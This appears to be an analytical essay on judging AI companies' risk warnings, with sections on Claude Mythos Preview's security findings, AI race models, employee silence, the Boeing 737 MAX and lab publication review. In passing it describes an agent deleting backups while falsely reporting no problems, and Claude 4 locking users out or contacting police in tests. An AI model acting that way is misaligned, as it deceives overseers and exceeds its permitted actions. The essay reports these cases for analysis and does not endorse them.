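Claiming that someone who warns of a risk has a vested interest can be as effective as criticising their evidence. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims promoted by scientists*, Barnes and colleagues (2018) showed people scientific claims, then criticisms of the research or the scientist. Learning that the scientist had a conflict of interest lowered people's belief in the claim about as much as reading a criticism of the data. Attacks on the scientist's education or general carelessness had little effect. The experiment did not involve warnings about a company's product, but it suggests that Rush's charge that his critics were protecting a market would persuade more people than OceanGate's complaint that Lochridge was not an engineer.

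Readers are right to take motives into account, but only up to a point. Suppose a particular danger has a 10% chance of being real. An independent expert would warn about it 90% of the time if it were real and 5% of the time if it were not. After hearing this expert's warning, a listener should put the chance at

(0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 67%.

If the warner sells a protective product and would raise a false alarm 30% of the time instead of 5%, the same calculation gives a 25% chance that the danger is real. The motive makes the warning much less convincing, but the listener should still be more worried than before hearing it. The warning would lower the listener's estimate below 10% only if the warner spoke up more often when the danger was false than when it was real, and someone selling protection has little reason to do that.

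The same reasoning applies to people who dismiss warnings. If a chief executive would call every warning nonsense, whether or not it was true, the dismissal should not change anyone's mind. Neither Huang's interest in selling chips nor Amodei's interest in selling AI models proves whether AI is dangerous or safe.

Motives matter even less when outsiders can examine the evidence. Engineers who maintain a program can check whether a reported security flaw exists, and the answer does not depend on whether the person who found it has something to sell. So Huang's explanation for the talk about cybersecurity was a poor reply to reports of specific flaws.

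### When a warning is wrong or too costly

Experts sometimes raise false alarms, and these can do harm, so someone who calls a warning harmful is not necessarily avoiding the question. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Hospitals were still short of radiologists years later, and the shortage would have been worse if students had taken his advice. Huang made a similar point in the spring of 2026, when he warned that scaring graduates away from software engineering would hurt a country that turned out to need more engineers.

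The more a precaution costs, the more probable the disaster must be to justify it. If a $1 million test could prevent a $100 million disaster, the test is worth paying for whenever the chance of disaster is above 1%. If the only remedy were a delay costing $60 million, the chance would have to exceed 60%. A company can therefore reasonably act on a doubtful warning when the precaution is cheap and refuse when it is expensive. Slowing down AI development would be far more expensive than the tests Lochridge wanted on one hull, so those who call for it need stronger evidence.

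People with no AI product to sell also doubt the more extreme predictions. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. But they argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the technology can do. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but don't assume that this would lead to superintelligence. Someone who fears catastrophe could respond that an AI system might do damage even if organisations are slow to change, and the two sides would still be discussing AI rather than each other's character.

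### How to tell a rebuttal from a label

Readers can test a reply to a warning by crossing out everything about the warner's character, imagination or interests, and about the effects of speaking up. Any remaining claims about the danger itself are the rebuttal.

Very little of Rush's email to McCallum would remain if its comments about critics were removed. He could have written that an independent laboratory had tested the hull and found no voids, or that the hull had survived many more pressure cycles than he planned to put it through. McCallum could then have asked to see the results. In his spring interview, Huang made claims about hiring and the demand for software that remain without the "God complex" remark, but he offered no such claims about human extinction, which he merely called "ridiculous".

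The crossed-out parts may still help governments decide how to talk about the risk. If Huang could show how much warnings had reduced investment in safety, governments should consider that in this decision, but they could not use it to estimate how large the risk was.

Warnings should face the same test. Lochridge's report would lose almost nothing, because it describes components, defects and proposed tests. Coxon wrote that "the people building AI earnestly believe that it could kill us all" within a few years. Apart from their belief, that sentence gives no reason to expect a catastrophe, so a listener should ask him what those people have seen that makes them believe it.

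## The charge that warnings are a form of marketing

Jacob Coxon also wrote in his resignation post, "This is not a marketing stunt." Critics have long suspected AI companies of exaggerating the dangers of their products because fear is good for business, so he had reason to expect the accusation. Huang implied the same when he said that creating a problem creates demand.

### What a company could gain from fear

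Serazio (2026), a professor of communication at Boston College, thinks that warnings about AI help to sell it, whether or not the people who give them intend it. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, he points out that AI companies are spending enormous sums before anyone knows whether the business will be profitable. They need investors and customers to believe that the technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a threat to humanity sounds powerful. Serazio jokes that an AI that could wipe out civilisation can surely handle a few work emails. He does not accuse anyone of lying, and he thinks the danger may also be real.

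*Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) lists ways companies may benefit from warning about extinction. Such talk can make a product sound sophisticated, make jobs at the company seem important and encourage investment. It can also shape the law. Frightened officials may turn to executives for advice, and burdensome rules may hold back smaller competitors. Lawmakers who concentrate on extinction may neglect copyright and surveillance. News outlets gain too, because dramatic stories attract readers. Bristow and colleagues do not conclude from this that the danger is imaginary.

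Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) go further in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, calling the alarm about AI "sophisticated marketing hype". They argue that saying a product could destroy civilisation presents it as powerful and therefore valuable in the market. They compare the alarm with a moral panic, in which the press and the authorities stir up fear of a marginal group, but argue that here the companies' own executives and investors spread the fear while asking for capital, subsidised energy and looser environmental rules.

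Serazio's own research gives some reason to doubt the charge. He studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as empowerment and efficiency. If fear persuaded ordinary customers, companies would presumably use it more in their advertising. Anthropic has used it at least once, in a July 2026 commercial about asking "hard questions" that implied AI could kill everyone, according to Landymore (2026) in *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All*. But the charge is more plausible when the audience is investors and governments, who care more about how powerful the technology will become than about its everyday uses.

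### Do warnings bring in money?

Critics rarely show that warnings have increased investment. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examined this claim as part of a wider argument that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They accept that investment and warnings grew together, with funding for generative AI rising almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion. But they found no evidence that the warnings caused the increase. They suggest a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rapid development that followed made more people worry.

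People who reject the charge that warnings are marketing think exaggerating the dangers would be a risky strategy for companies, because frightened voters and politicians might demand stricter regulation. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries usually played down the risks of their products.

Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so he also has a stake in the answer. The philosophers did not measure the effect of warnings either. Even if ChatGPT explains most of the boom, warnings may have added to it. To find out, a researcher would need to see how investors reacted to a warning that contained no other news about what a company's models could do, but few such warnings exist.

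Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls the marketing story and its variants "clearly false". He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at major AI conferences. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power at 10% or higher. He also shows that some executives held these views long before they could profit from them. In October 2013, Dario Amodei was debating how to prevent superintelligence from destroying humanity. He did not work in technology at the time, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed.

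This is strong evidence against the idea that companies invented the danger, and it weakens Luccioni and LaCroix's claim that the industry's leaders are the main source of alarm. It does not refute Serazio's argument, which allows that the people giving warnings may be sincere. Competition can reward sincere alarm just as it rewards sincere optimism. If investors prefer founders who expect AI to be powerful enough to threaten humanity, those founders will get the money and the publicity, and the public will hear more alarm than the average founder feels.

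### Claude Mythos Preview

The charge drew the most attention after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model found thousands of serious flaws in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One, in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone undetected for 16 years in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times. The model also combined several flaws in Linux to take complete control of a computer.

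Anthropic said such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who would not use them safely, and that the damage "could be severe". It decided not to release the model to the public. Eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, would use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, and more than 40 other organisations would also have access. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source security.

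The announcement also had the features of a product launch. It reported that the model had the highest scores yet on several coding tests. Once their free use ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (words or parts of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

Sam Altman made his remark about "fear-based marketing" two weeks later, on the Core Memory podcast episode *The Great Reset At OpenAI*. OpenAI was then competing hard with Anthropic for business customers. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, told staff that Anthropic's story was "built on fear" and on the belief that AI should be restricted and left in the hands of a few. Anthropic had just reported sales running at $30 billion a year, ahead of OpenAI's $25 billion. The column's writer disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic,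 but the memo and the figures do not depend on his opinion.

Altman had given similar warnings. In 2015 he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and in 2023 he signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He could still be right about Anthropic, but his own warnings make it hard for him to argue that only a company looking for customers would talk this way.

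People with less to gain were also divided. The software developer Simon Willison thought that restricting the model sounded necessary (Willison, 2026, *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*). On my Om's *The Myth, the Mythos and the Man* (2026) took the model's name as a clue to Anthropic's attitude, since a myth is a story that people receive without verifying. That criticism applies better to Amodei's claim that humanity is entering a "rite of passage" than to a list of software flaws, which programmers can check.

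### What happened after April

Later events supported the claim about the model's abilities. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Finding it took 60 hours and cost about $100,000, although experts had reviewed HAWK for two years as a possible US standard. HAWK's designers withdrew the method the next day, according to PostQuantum.com. They had strong reason to look for a mistake in Anthropic's work, so their withdrawal is stronger evidence than Anthropic's own statements. But nobody was using HAWK yet, so the attack put no one in danger.

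The number of software flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The technology site Clubic reported that the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI, and that the share of flaws that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%.

A steady share still means more flaws as the total grows, since 1.4% of 100,000 is 1,400, whereas the same share of the 2025 total is fewer than 700. If AI had mostly found flaws that no attacker cared about, the share should have fallen. However, a successful effort to find and repair flaws would also produce a surge in recorded flaws, and the figures do not show how much damage the attacks did.

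On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not of a new kind, and the agency thought good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

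Anthropic was therefore right about what its model could do, and largely right that attackers would soon have help from AI. Its warning of severe damage is harder to judge. The UK report describes milder damage, but a successful warning prevents some of the harm it predicts. If the partners fixed the worst flaws before attackers found them, the year would look much the same as if Anthropic had exaggerated.

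### Warnings and the rules for rivals

A company can also profit from rules it asks for. Regulatory capture happens when rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. He also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

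Sacks was replying to Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, who had just published a speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Clark argued that modern AI systems show signs of something complex that nobody can fully explain or predict, which he found "inherently very scary". He called Sacks's attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later Amodei published a long reply to what he called "inaccurate claims" about the company's policies. He mentioned that Anthropic had publicly praised some of President Trump's orders on AI (Bloomberg, *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official*, 2025). He also described "speaking honestly about risks and benefits" as part of the company's founding principle (Amodei, 2025).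 A rule could still help Anthropic even if the company agreed with the government and meant well, so it is more useful to ask who would pay for the rules it wants.

Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. In Fortune's (2026) account of the charge, Anthropic would use fear to obtain strict rules that only it could easily follow, and those rules would eliminate start-ups and freely available models. Fixed costs make this possible. If safety tests cost every developer $20 million a year, a company with $30 billion in sales would spend less than 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a start-up with $200 million in sales would spend 10%.

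However, the rule that Amodei proposed in July 2026 would require testing before release for all sufficiently capable models and exempt less capable ones from start-ups and universities, according to Quartz (2026). Most small companies would pay nothing. A start-up would bear the cost only once it came close to the leaders, which is when it would begin to threaten Anthropic's business. But the most capable models could also do the most harm, so someone who cared only about safety might write the same exemption. In the same proposals, Amodei asked for action against large-scale distillation, which would protect Anthropic from companies that copy its models.

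OpenAI's record fits the capture theory less well. The company's leaders warned about AI for years, but it lobbied against a California safety bill and tried to weaken the European Union's AI Act, according to Platformer. It also supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability for serious harm if they published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. That protection would have benefited OpenAI more directly than burdening a competitor would.

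Warnings can also hurt the companies that give them. Another critic quoted by Fortune complained that Amodei was encouraging the public's dislike of AI and opposition to new data centres, which Anthropic needs as much as its rivals do. A company could still benefit if its rivals suffered more, but the risk to its own business makes fear a less attractive strategy than Sacks suggests.

### When rivals think a warning is inflated

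Suspicion of marketing can do harm even when a warning is honest. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines two competing laboratories. Each has a private system for detecting danger and must decide whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

In the model, laboratories that fear losing their place in the race wait until the risk is too high before they act. The paper calls this a hysteresis trap, after the scientific term for a response that lags behind its cause. Suppose a safety project costs a laboratory 10 and prevents an accident that would cost it 100. The project is worthwhile once the chance of an accident exceeds 10%. But if the laboratory pauses alone to do the project, it also loses customers worth 40 to its rival, which raises the threshold to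 50%. At a risk of 30%, both laboratories would gain by pausing together, yet neither will pause unless it trusts the other to do the same. A warning does not create that trust if the rival regards it as a sales pitch or a trick to slow it down.

The paper also finds that a laboratory can undermine trust in shared evidence by selecting what to disclose so that the danger looks worse. Suppose laboratory A runs ten tests. Each gives an alarming result 60% of the time if the danger is real and 10% of the time if it is not. Laboratory B starts out thinking that there is a 20% chance of real danger. If B picked one test at random and saw an alarming result, its estimate would rise to

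(0.2 × 0.6) ÷ (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 60%.

If A instead chooses which result to show, and shows an alarming one whenever it has one, B learns much less. Even without any danger, at least one of A's ten results would be alarming 65% of the time, so B's estimate rises only to 28%. If all ten were alarming, the danger would be almost certain, but B would still see only one result and assume that A had chosen it.

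A could solve this problem by letting B choose the tests or repeat them. The paper similarly concludes that a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves. It also proposes a way to score early warnings, based on a published safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) about AI systems that secretly pursue their own goals.

Project Glasswing gave some of Anthropic's competitors this kind of access. Google, which also trains frontier models, could run Mythos Preview on its own software. OpenAI was not among the launch partners, and its chief executive dismissed the announcement. That fits the model, but access does not guarantee belief, since Nvidia was a partner and Huang still made his remark about cybersecurity in September.

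*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a small disaster would hardly slow a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, even though it might seem more persuasive than any test result. Each competitor would believe the danger was greater but would still have the same reason to try to finish first. According to the paper, a disaster would help only if it led governments to change what the competitors stand to gain or lose, for instance by making them pay for the harm they cause.

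### How to test a warning

A warning is credible if a company would lose by giving it falsely. The size of a company's sacrifice can mislead the many people who judge warnings by it. Suppose a warning brings publicity worth $150 million and the company gives away $100 million in services to show it is serious. An honest company comes out $50 million ahead, and so does one that made the danger up. The gift shows only that the company expects to gain more than $100 million in return.

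For a sacrifice to show that a company's warning is sincere, it has to cost an exaggerator more than an honest company. Holding back a product can meet this condition. Suppose a public release would earn either company $300 million, but releasing a dangerous model would later cost $250 million in lawsuits and lost customers. An honest company, whose model is dangerous, gives up only $50 million by holding it back, while an exaggerator gives up the full $300 million. If the publicity from warning people and restricting the product is worth $150 million, only the honest company gains by doing so.

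Anthropic partly passes this test. It gave up public sales of its best model, which counts for more than the $100 million in free use, because free use costs a company less than the list price and may turn partners into paying customers. But Dresser also wrote in the memo that Anthropic had failed to obtain enough computing power. If so, it could not have served many more customers anyway, and holding the model back cost it less than it seemed to. In the example, if a shortage of computing power limited the earnings from a public release to $100 million, an exaggerator would gain $50 million by pretending that the model was too dangerous.

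Checks by outsiders can remove the temptation to exaggerate. If the exaggerating company would lose $200 million when caught, lying stops being profitable once the chance of exposure exceeds 25%. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux could confirm the flaws that Anthropic described, which they had already repaired. For many unrepaired flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code that is calculated from a document and changes if the document does. When Anthropic releases the full description, anyone can recalculate the code to confirm that the description has not changed since April. This lets a company commit to a claim without helping attackers. But a hash does not prove that a flaw is serious, and outsiders cannot judge that until the details are released.

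A company's later behaviour also matters, because it is easy to be cautious for a short time. In April, Anthropic said it would develop safeguards against the model's most dangerous outputs before offering models like Mythos widely. In October it opened access to more security professionals, but they had to apply and qualify for one of three levels, which is consistent with its April statement. If it had sold the same abilities to everyone a month after the announcement, with no new safeguards, Altman's description would have been fair.

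Warnings about human extinction do worse on all of these tests. They are easy to make, no programmer can check them, and the companies that give them continue to build more powerful models. Their leaders can reply that competitors would build the models anyway, so stopping alone would achieve little. That may be true, but a company that was exaggerating would say the same thing. A company's support for rules that would bind it as well as its competitors is more informative, and here Amodei's call for compulsory testing does more for his credibility than OpenAI's lobbying does for Altman's. The views of researchers with nothing to sell are better evidence about the danger itself than those of either man.

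### Why a true warning can still be good for business

These tests leave out whether the company profits, because profit is a poor guide to whether a warning is true. Anthropic says Mythos Preview can break into software because it is generally good at writing and understanding code, which is what customers pay for. The company could not have described the danger accurately without also advertising that skill. It would have benefited from the publicity whether it was being honest or exaggerating, and either way rivals would have had a reason to speed up their own work.

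The charge applies only to dangers that come from a product's strengths. When Aldwick's agent deletes backups and reports no problems, the fault is dangerous, but no hospital would buy the agent because of it. A company that publicises its model's frightening abilities while saying little about its ordinary failures is choosing its warnings for their sales value, even if every one of them is true. Readers can therefore learn more about a company's honesty from its admissions of embarrassing faults than from its warnings about powerful abilities.

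## How unwelcome findings are held back inside a firm

Before a company can admit an embarrassing fault, one employee has to find it, others have to describe it to their superiors, and someone else has to approve the public statement. Information can be lost at every step, sometimes without anyone deciding to hide it. The models of Verrecchia, Dye and Ding omit these steps and represent a company as one person who knows about a danger and decides whether to mention it.

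### From a test log to a system card

Aldwick's tester has to decide whether to tell her manager about the 3 runs in 2,000 in which the agent deleted backups and falsely reported no problems. If she does, the manager tells the head of product that the team is looking into a rare backup error. The head of product has one slide for test results and writes on it that 99.85% of runs passed. A lawyer removes any mention of the agent's false reports from the draft system card because a hospital could quote it in a lawsuit. The communications team shortens the rest to "in rare cases the agent may take unintended actions".

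Every version is true, but no hospital learns that it should keep separate copies. The chief executive, who saw only the slide, can sincerely tell investors that the tests went well. Internal records would then show that the chief executive had not lied, even though the company as a whole had misled its customers.

If a warning must pass through five people and each passes it on intact 80% of the time, only 33% of warnings reach the public intact. Making one of the five perfectly reliable raises that to 41%, so a company gains little by reforming only its publication rules.

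The Decision Lab's *The MUM Effect* describes a 1986 study by Janet Fulk and Sirish Mani, who listed four ways subordinates distort messages: passing on only some of them, shortening parts, withholding useful information and changing the content. Fulk and Mani surveyed more than 300 employees of a large public utility. Employees distorted messages less when they trusted their supervisors and found them supportive, and more when they were unsure of their own responsibilities.

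### Why people hesitate to pass on bad news

People hesitate to pass on bad news even when they have no boss to fear. In 1970 the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser recruited participants for what was supposedly a comparison of deodorants. The participants overheard a message that a man called Glenn Lester should phone home at once for either very good or very bad news. Lester then walked in. Nine participants immediately gave him the full message when the news was good, but only two did when it was bad. Those with bad news more often told him to call home without mentioning whether the news was good or bad.

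Rosen and Tesser called this the MUM effect, for keeping "Mum about Undesirable Messages". Psychologists still disagree about its cause. Charles Bond and Evan Anderson had participants give people their test results, and found that participants delayed bad results only if they thought they were visible to the recipient. This suggests they were protecting their own image. Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark. Among the 309 students in the analysis, reluctance to share the mark averaged 5.44 on a seven-point scale if the friend had failed and 2.27 if the friend had passed. Fear of upsetting the friend predicted reluctance much better than fear of blame did.

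An engineer reporting to a manager probably has more reason to worry about her image than a student talking to a friend. The severity of the news matters too. *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008) describes an experiment in which participants had to give a stranger a high, medium or low test score. The lower the score, the longer they waited. If the same happens with hazards, employees will take longest to report the most serious findings.

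### What employees keep from their managers

In 2000 the management scholars Elizabeth Morrison and Frances Milliken proposed that silence can become a habit across a whole organisation. In their model, employees see what happens to colleagues who speak up, discuss it, and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. That belief can then spread from one forbidden subject to many others.

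Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees from industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Thirty-four of them (85%) had at least once kept back a concern they considered important. Only about half generally felt comfortable raising problems with their superiors. They most often kept quiet about the poor performance of a colleague or boss (37.5%), followed by problems with how the organisation worked (35%). A fifth had kept quiet about ethics or fairness.

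Thirty per cent feared a label such as "troublemaker" or "complainer", 27.5% feared damaging relationships they relied on, 25% thought speaking up would change nothing, and 22.5% feared punishment. Others mentioned their own inexperience or an organisation that discouraged criticism. Of the 34 who had kept quiet, 26 believed that colleagues knew about the same problem and were also uncomfortable raising it. Three later studies by Morrison, Kelly See and Caitlin Pan found that a sense of powerlessness plays a key role in employees' silence (NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don't Speak Up*).

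The 85% includes every interviewee who had stayed silent at work even once in their career, so it does not measure how often employees conceal hazards. The interviewees were also part-time business students who had volunteered for a study of speaking up at work. Few of their examples involved physical danger, which people may be more willing to report.

None of the reasons for staying silent that Milliken and colleagues list involves a competitor. Employees would therefore keep some bad news to themselves even in a company without rivals, so a missing warning is poor evidence of commercial pressure. Competition could still make the silence worse, because a tester who delays a launch hurts her colleagues more when a rival is about to launch too. Milliken and colleagues did not test this in their interviews.

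Managers who don't account for this silence become overconfident. If an executive thinks there is a 20% chance that a product has a serious fault, and her staff would report such a fault 90% of the time, hearing nothing should lower her estimate to 2.4%. If they would report it 30% of the time, her estimate should fall only to 15%. An executive who punishes critics, as OceanGate's Stockton Rush did, learns less from silence but may find it just as reassuring.

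### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. US congressional investigators obtained about 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, and published their findings in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Much of the evidence, however, consists of Boeing's own documents.

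Boeing's main rival, Airbus, launched the A320neo in December 2010, promising that its engines would improve fuel efficiency by up to 15%. A month later, the head of Boeing's airliner division told staff that he did not expect to put new engines on the 737. That spring, according to the *New York Times*, American Airlines warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of Airbus planes. American had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. By August, Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. An industry analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, against $10 billion for an entirely new aircraft.

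The engines were larger and sat further forward and higher, so the nose tended to pitch up in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the aircraft and the oncoming air. Before both crashes the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could not recover.

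Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training. Its chief project engineer, Michael Teal, called this a "design objective". In December 2011, Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training. With 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, Southwest could have claimed up to $391 million.

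In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. No rule required Boeing to tell the FAA, airlines or their pilots about it, and the House committee found no evidence that it did.

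In June 2013 Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system. According to the meeting minutes, calling it a new function could bring "a greater certification and training impact". In March 2016 managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power at low speeds. Hours later Boeing asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the officials who agreed did not know about the redesign.

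Some warnings never reached the managers who needed them. Teal approved the redesign without knowing that MCAS used only one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond. Engineers had asked about the single sensor in 2015. After a test flight in June 2016, they also raised concerns about false readings and repeated activation, but colleagues discounted them. One replied that repeated activation was not a safety issue, except that a pilot might fight the system and gradually end up badly out of trim, which is close to what happened in the crashes.

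The FAA had authorised some Boeing employees to check designs on its behalf. At least four of them knew about the ten-second result, and the committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. In an internal survey in 2016, 39% of the authorised employees who responded perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey is further evidence of the fear that Milliken's interviewees described, but it cannot show that pressure caused any particular omission.

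In August 2017 Boeing found a different fault. A cockpit alert meant to warn pilots when the aircraft's two angle sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft. Boeing drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it, and planned to fix the alert in 2020. By the first crash it had delivered about 200 aircraft with the fault. The manual it gave Lion Air, the airline involved, still described the alert as if it worked.

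The table separates what the records establish about competition from what they only suggest.

| Boeing's decision | Evidence of a commercial motive | Link to competition |
|---|---|---|
| Put new engines on the 737 | Airbus was winning orders from a loyal Boeing customer | Documented |
| Avoid simulator training | The Southwest contract put a price on failure | Commercial pressure documented, Airbus's role inferred |
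| Present MCAS as part of an older system | Records mention cost, certification and training | Motive documented, Airbus's role inferred |
| Remove MCAS from the manual | The removal suited the training goal, but the committee could not tell whether it was coordinated with the redesign | Inferred |
| Keep the ten-second result internal | Boeing noted that no rule required it to share the documents | Inferred |
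| Leave the notice about the alert unsent | The committee established the omission but not a competitive motive | Not established |

Pressure to deliver aircraft also affected how managers received warnings. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the 737 factory who was worried about rushed work and exhausted staff, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that "all my internal warning bells are going off". Pierson testified that when they met, he said the military would halt production over such problems, and the programme head replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." After the first crash Pierson wrote to Boeing's chief executive, its lawyers and its board, and the board never answered. He did not know about the flaws in MCAS.

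In January 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA but agreed to defer prosecution. Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion in penalties and compensation, most of it for airlines. In the agreement, the department blamed two technical pilots, who learned in November 2016 that MCAS could operate at much lower speeds than Boeing had told the FAA and did not inform the agency. The department concluded that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not facilitated it. The House committee put far more blame on management. Prosecutors charged only one of the pilots, Mark Forkner, and a jury acquitted him in March 2022.

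Forkner asked to remove MCAS from the manual in March 2016. If he learned about its wider range only in November, he made the request without knowing that his company had approved the redesign that same day. His colleagues may have failed to tell him what had changed, although the timing looks like a cover-up.

By January 2020 Boeing had estimated the cost of the crashes at nearly $19 billion. For a company that cared only about money, saving $391 million would justify raising the chance of such a loss by at most two percentage points. The committee's findings contain no sign that anyone at Boeing made this calculation. A contract specified the savings, while knowledge of the danger was scattered among engineers, test pilots and managers.

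### Publication review at AI companies

At an AI company, the last step is often deciding whether to publish a research paper. In April 2025 Melissa Heikkilä and Stephen Morris reported in the *Financial Times* that Google DeepMind had tightened its publication rules, placing a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and requiring researchers to convince several colleagues that a paper should be published. Former researchers said the company had become especially wary of publishing work that could help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than rivals such as OpenAI's GPT-4.

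An embargo on a new method prevents copying by competitors, which is the proprietary cost in Verrecchia's model, and customers lose little by waiting for publication. Blocking an unfavourable comparison mainly keeps customers from learning which product is safer. It protects no invention, because competitors can run the same tests on a publicly available model.

Google DeepMind replied that it remained committed to research and that its teams could still publish. A person close to the company told the *Financial Times* that it did not block papers about security flaws, but gave the affected companies time to fix them first. The newspaper also heard that DeepMind had stopped a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publication might look like retaliation. That paper would have embarrassed a competitor, so the wish to win customers does not alone explain the decision. Rivals may prefer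 an unspoken agreement not to publish each other's faults.

Most of these accounts came from unnamed current and former employees, who may remember their own rejected papers best. The link to competition is still more direct than in much of the Boeing case, because the sources said competitors were a reason for the rules.

In December 2025 *WIRED* reported, citing four people, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on how AI might harm the economy. Tom Cunningham, a member of its economic research team, had left that September. In a parting message he told colleagues that the team faced a growing tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company.

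Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal message that the company should talk about hard subjects, but that because it was putting AI into the world, it should also "build the solutions". A spokesperson told *WIRED* that the team did rigorous work on disruption as well as benefits, and that OpenAI had expanded its economic research.

A company that creates a problem should help solve it. But as a condition for publishing, Kwon's principle would favour minor problems over serious ones, because the hardest problems are the least likely to have a solution ready. It would also keep unsolved problems from governments and outside economists who might solve them.

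Rivalry for customers explains little here, because news that AI destroys jobs would hurt OpenAI's competitors about as much as OpenAI. Concern about investors, regulators and public opinion is a more plausible commercial motive, but Cunningham's message does not prove that this concern decided what happened to any particular study.

AI companies do publish unwelcome findings. In its May 2025 system card for Claude 4, Anthropic disclosed that in some tests the model locked users out of computer systems or emailed journalists and the police about apparent wrongdoing. The disclosure brought Anthropic hostile headlines, which a competitor could avoid by not running such tests or by keeping the results private.

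### Security, quality and selective approval

A company can be justified in delaying a paper or removing details from it if publishing would create a security risk, as with Anthropic's unpatched flaws, or if a method for supervising AI systems might also make them more capable. These concerns rarely justify hiding a finding that one chatbot gives unsafe answers more often than another, or that employment has fallen in some occupation.

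Much research also stays unpublished because it is weak, or because writing it up would take researchers away from something more useful. A careful reviewer would be right to stop an economic study based on incomplete data, for example, because it might mislead the public. Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, wrote in July 2025 that much of the company's safety work was unpublished and that the company should release more. His account alone does not show that managers suppressed anything.

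Competition can lead a company to withhold even findings that reflect well on it. In 2025, Sandhaus and colleagues studied why makers of self-driving cars share so little crash data and found that the companies regard safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

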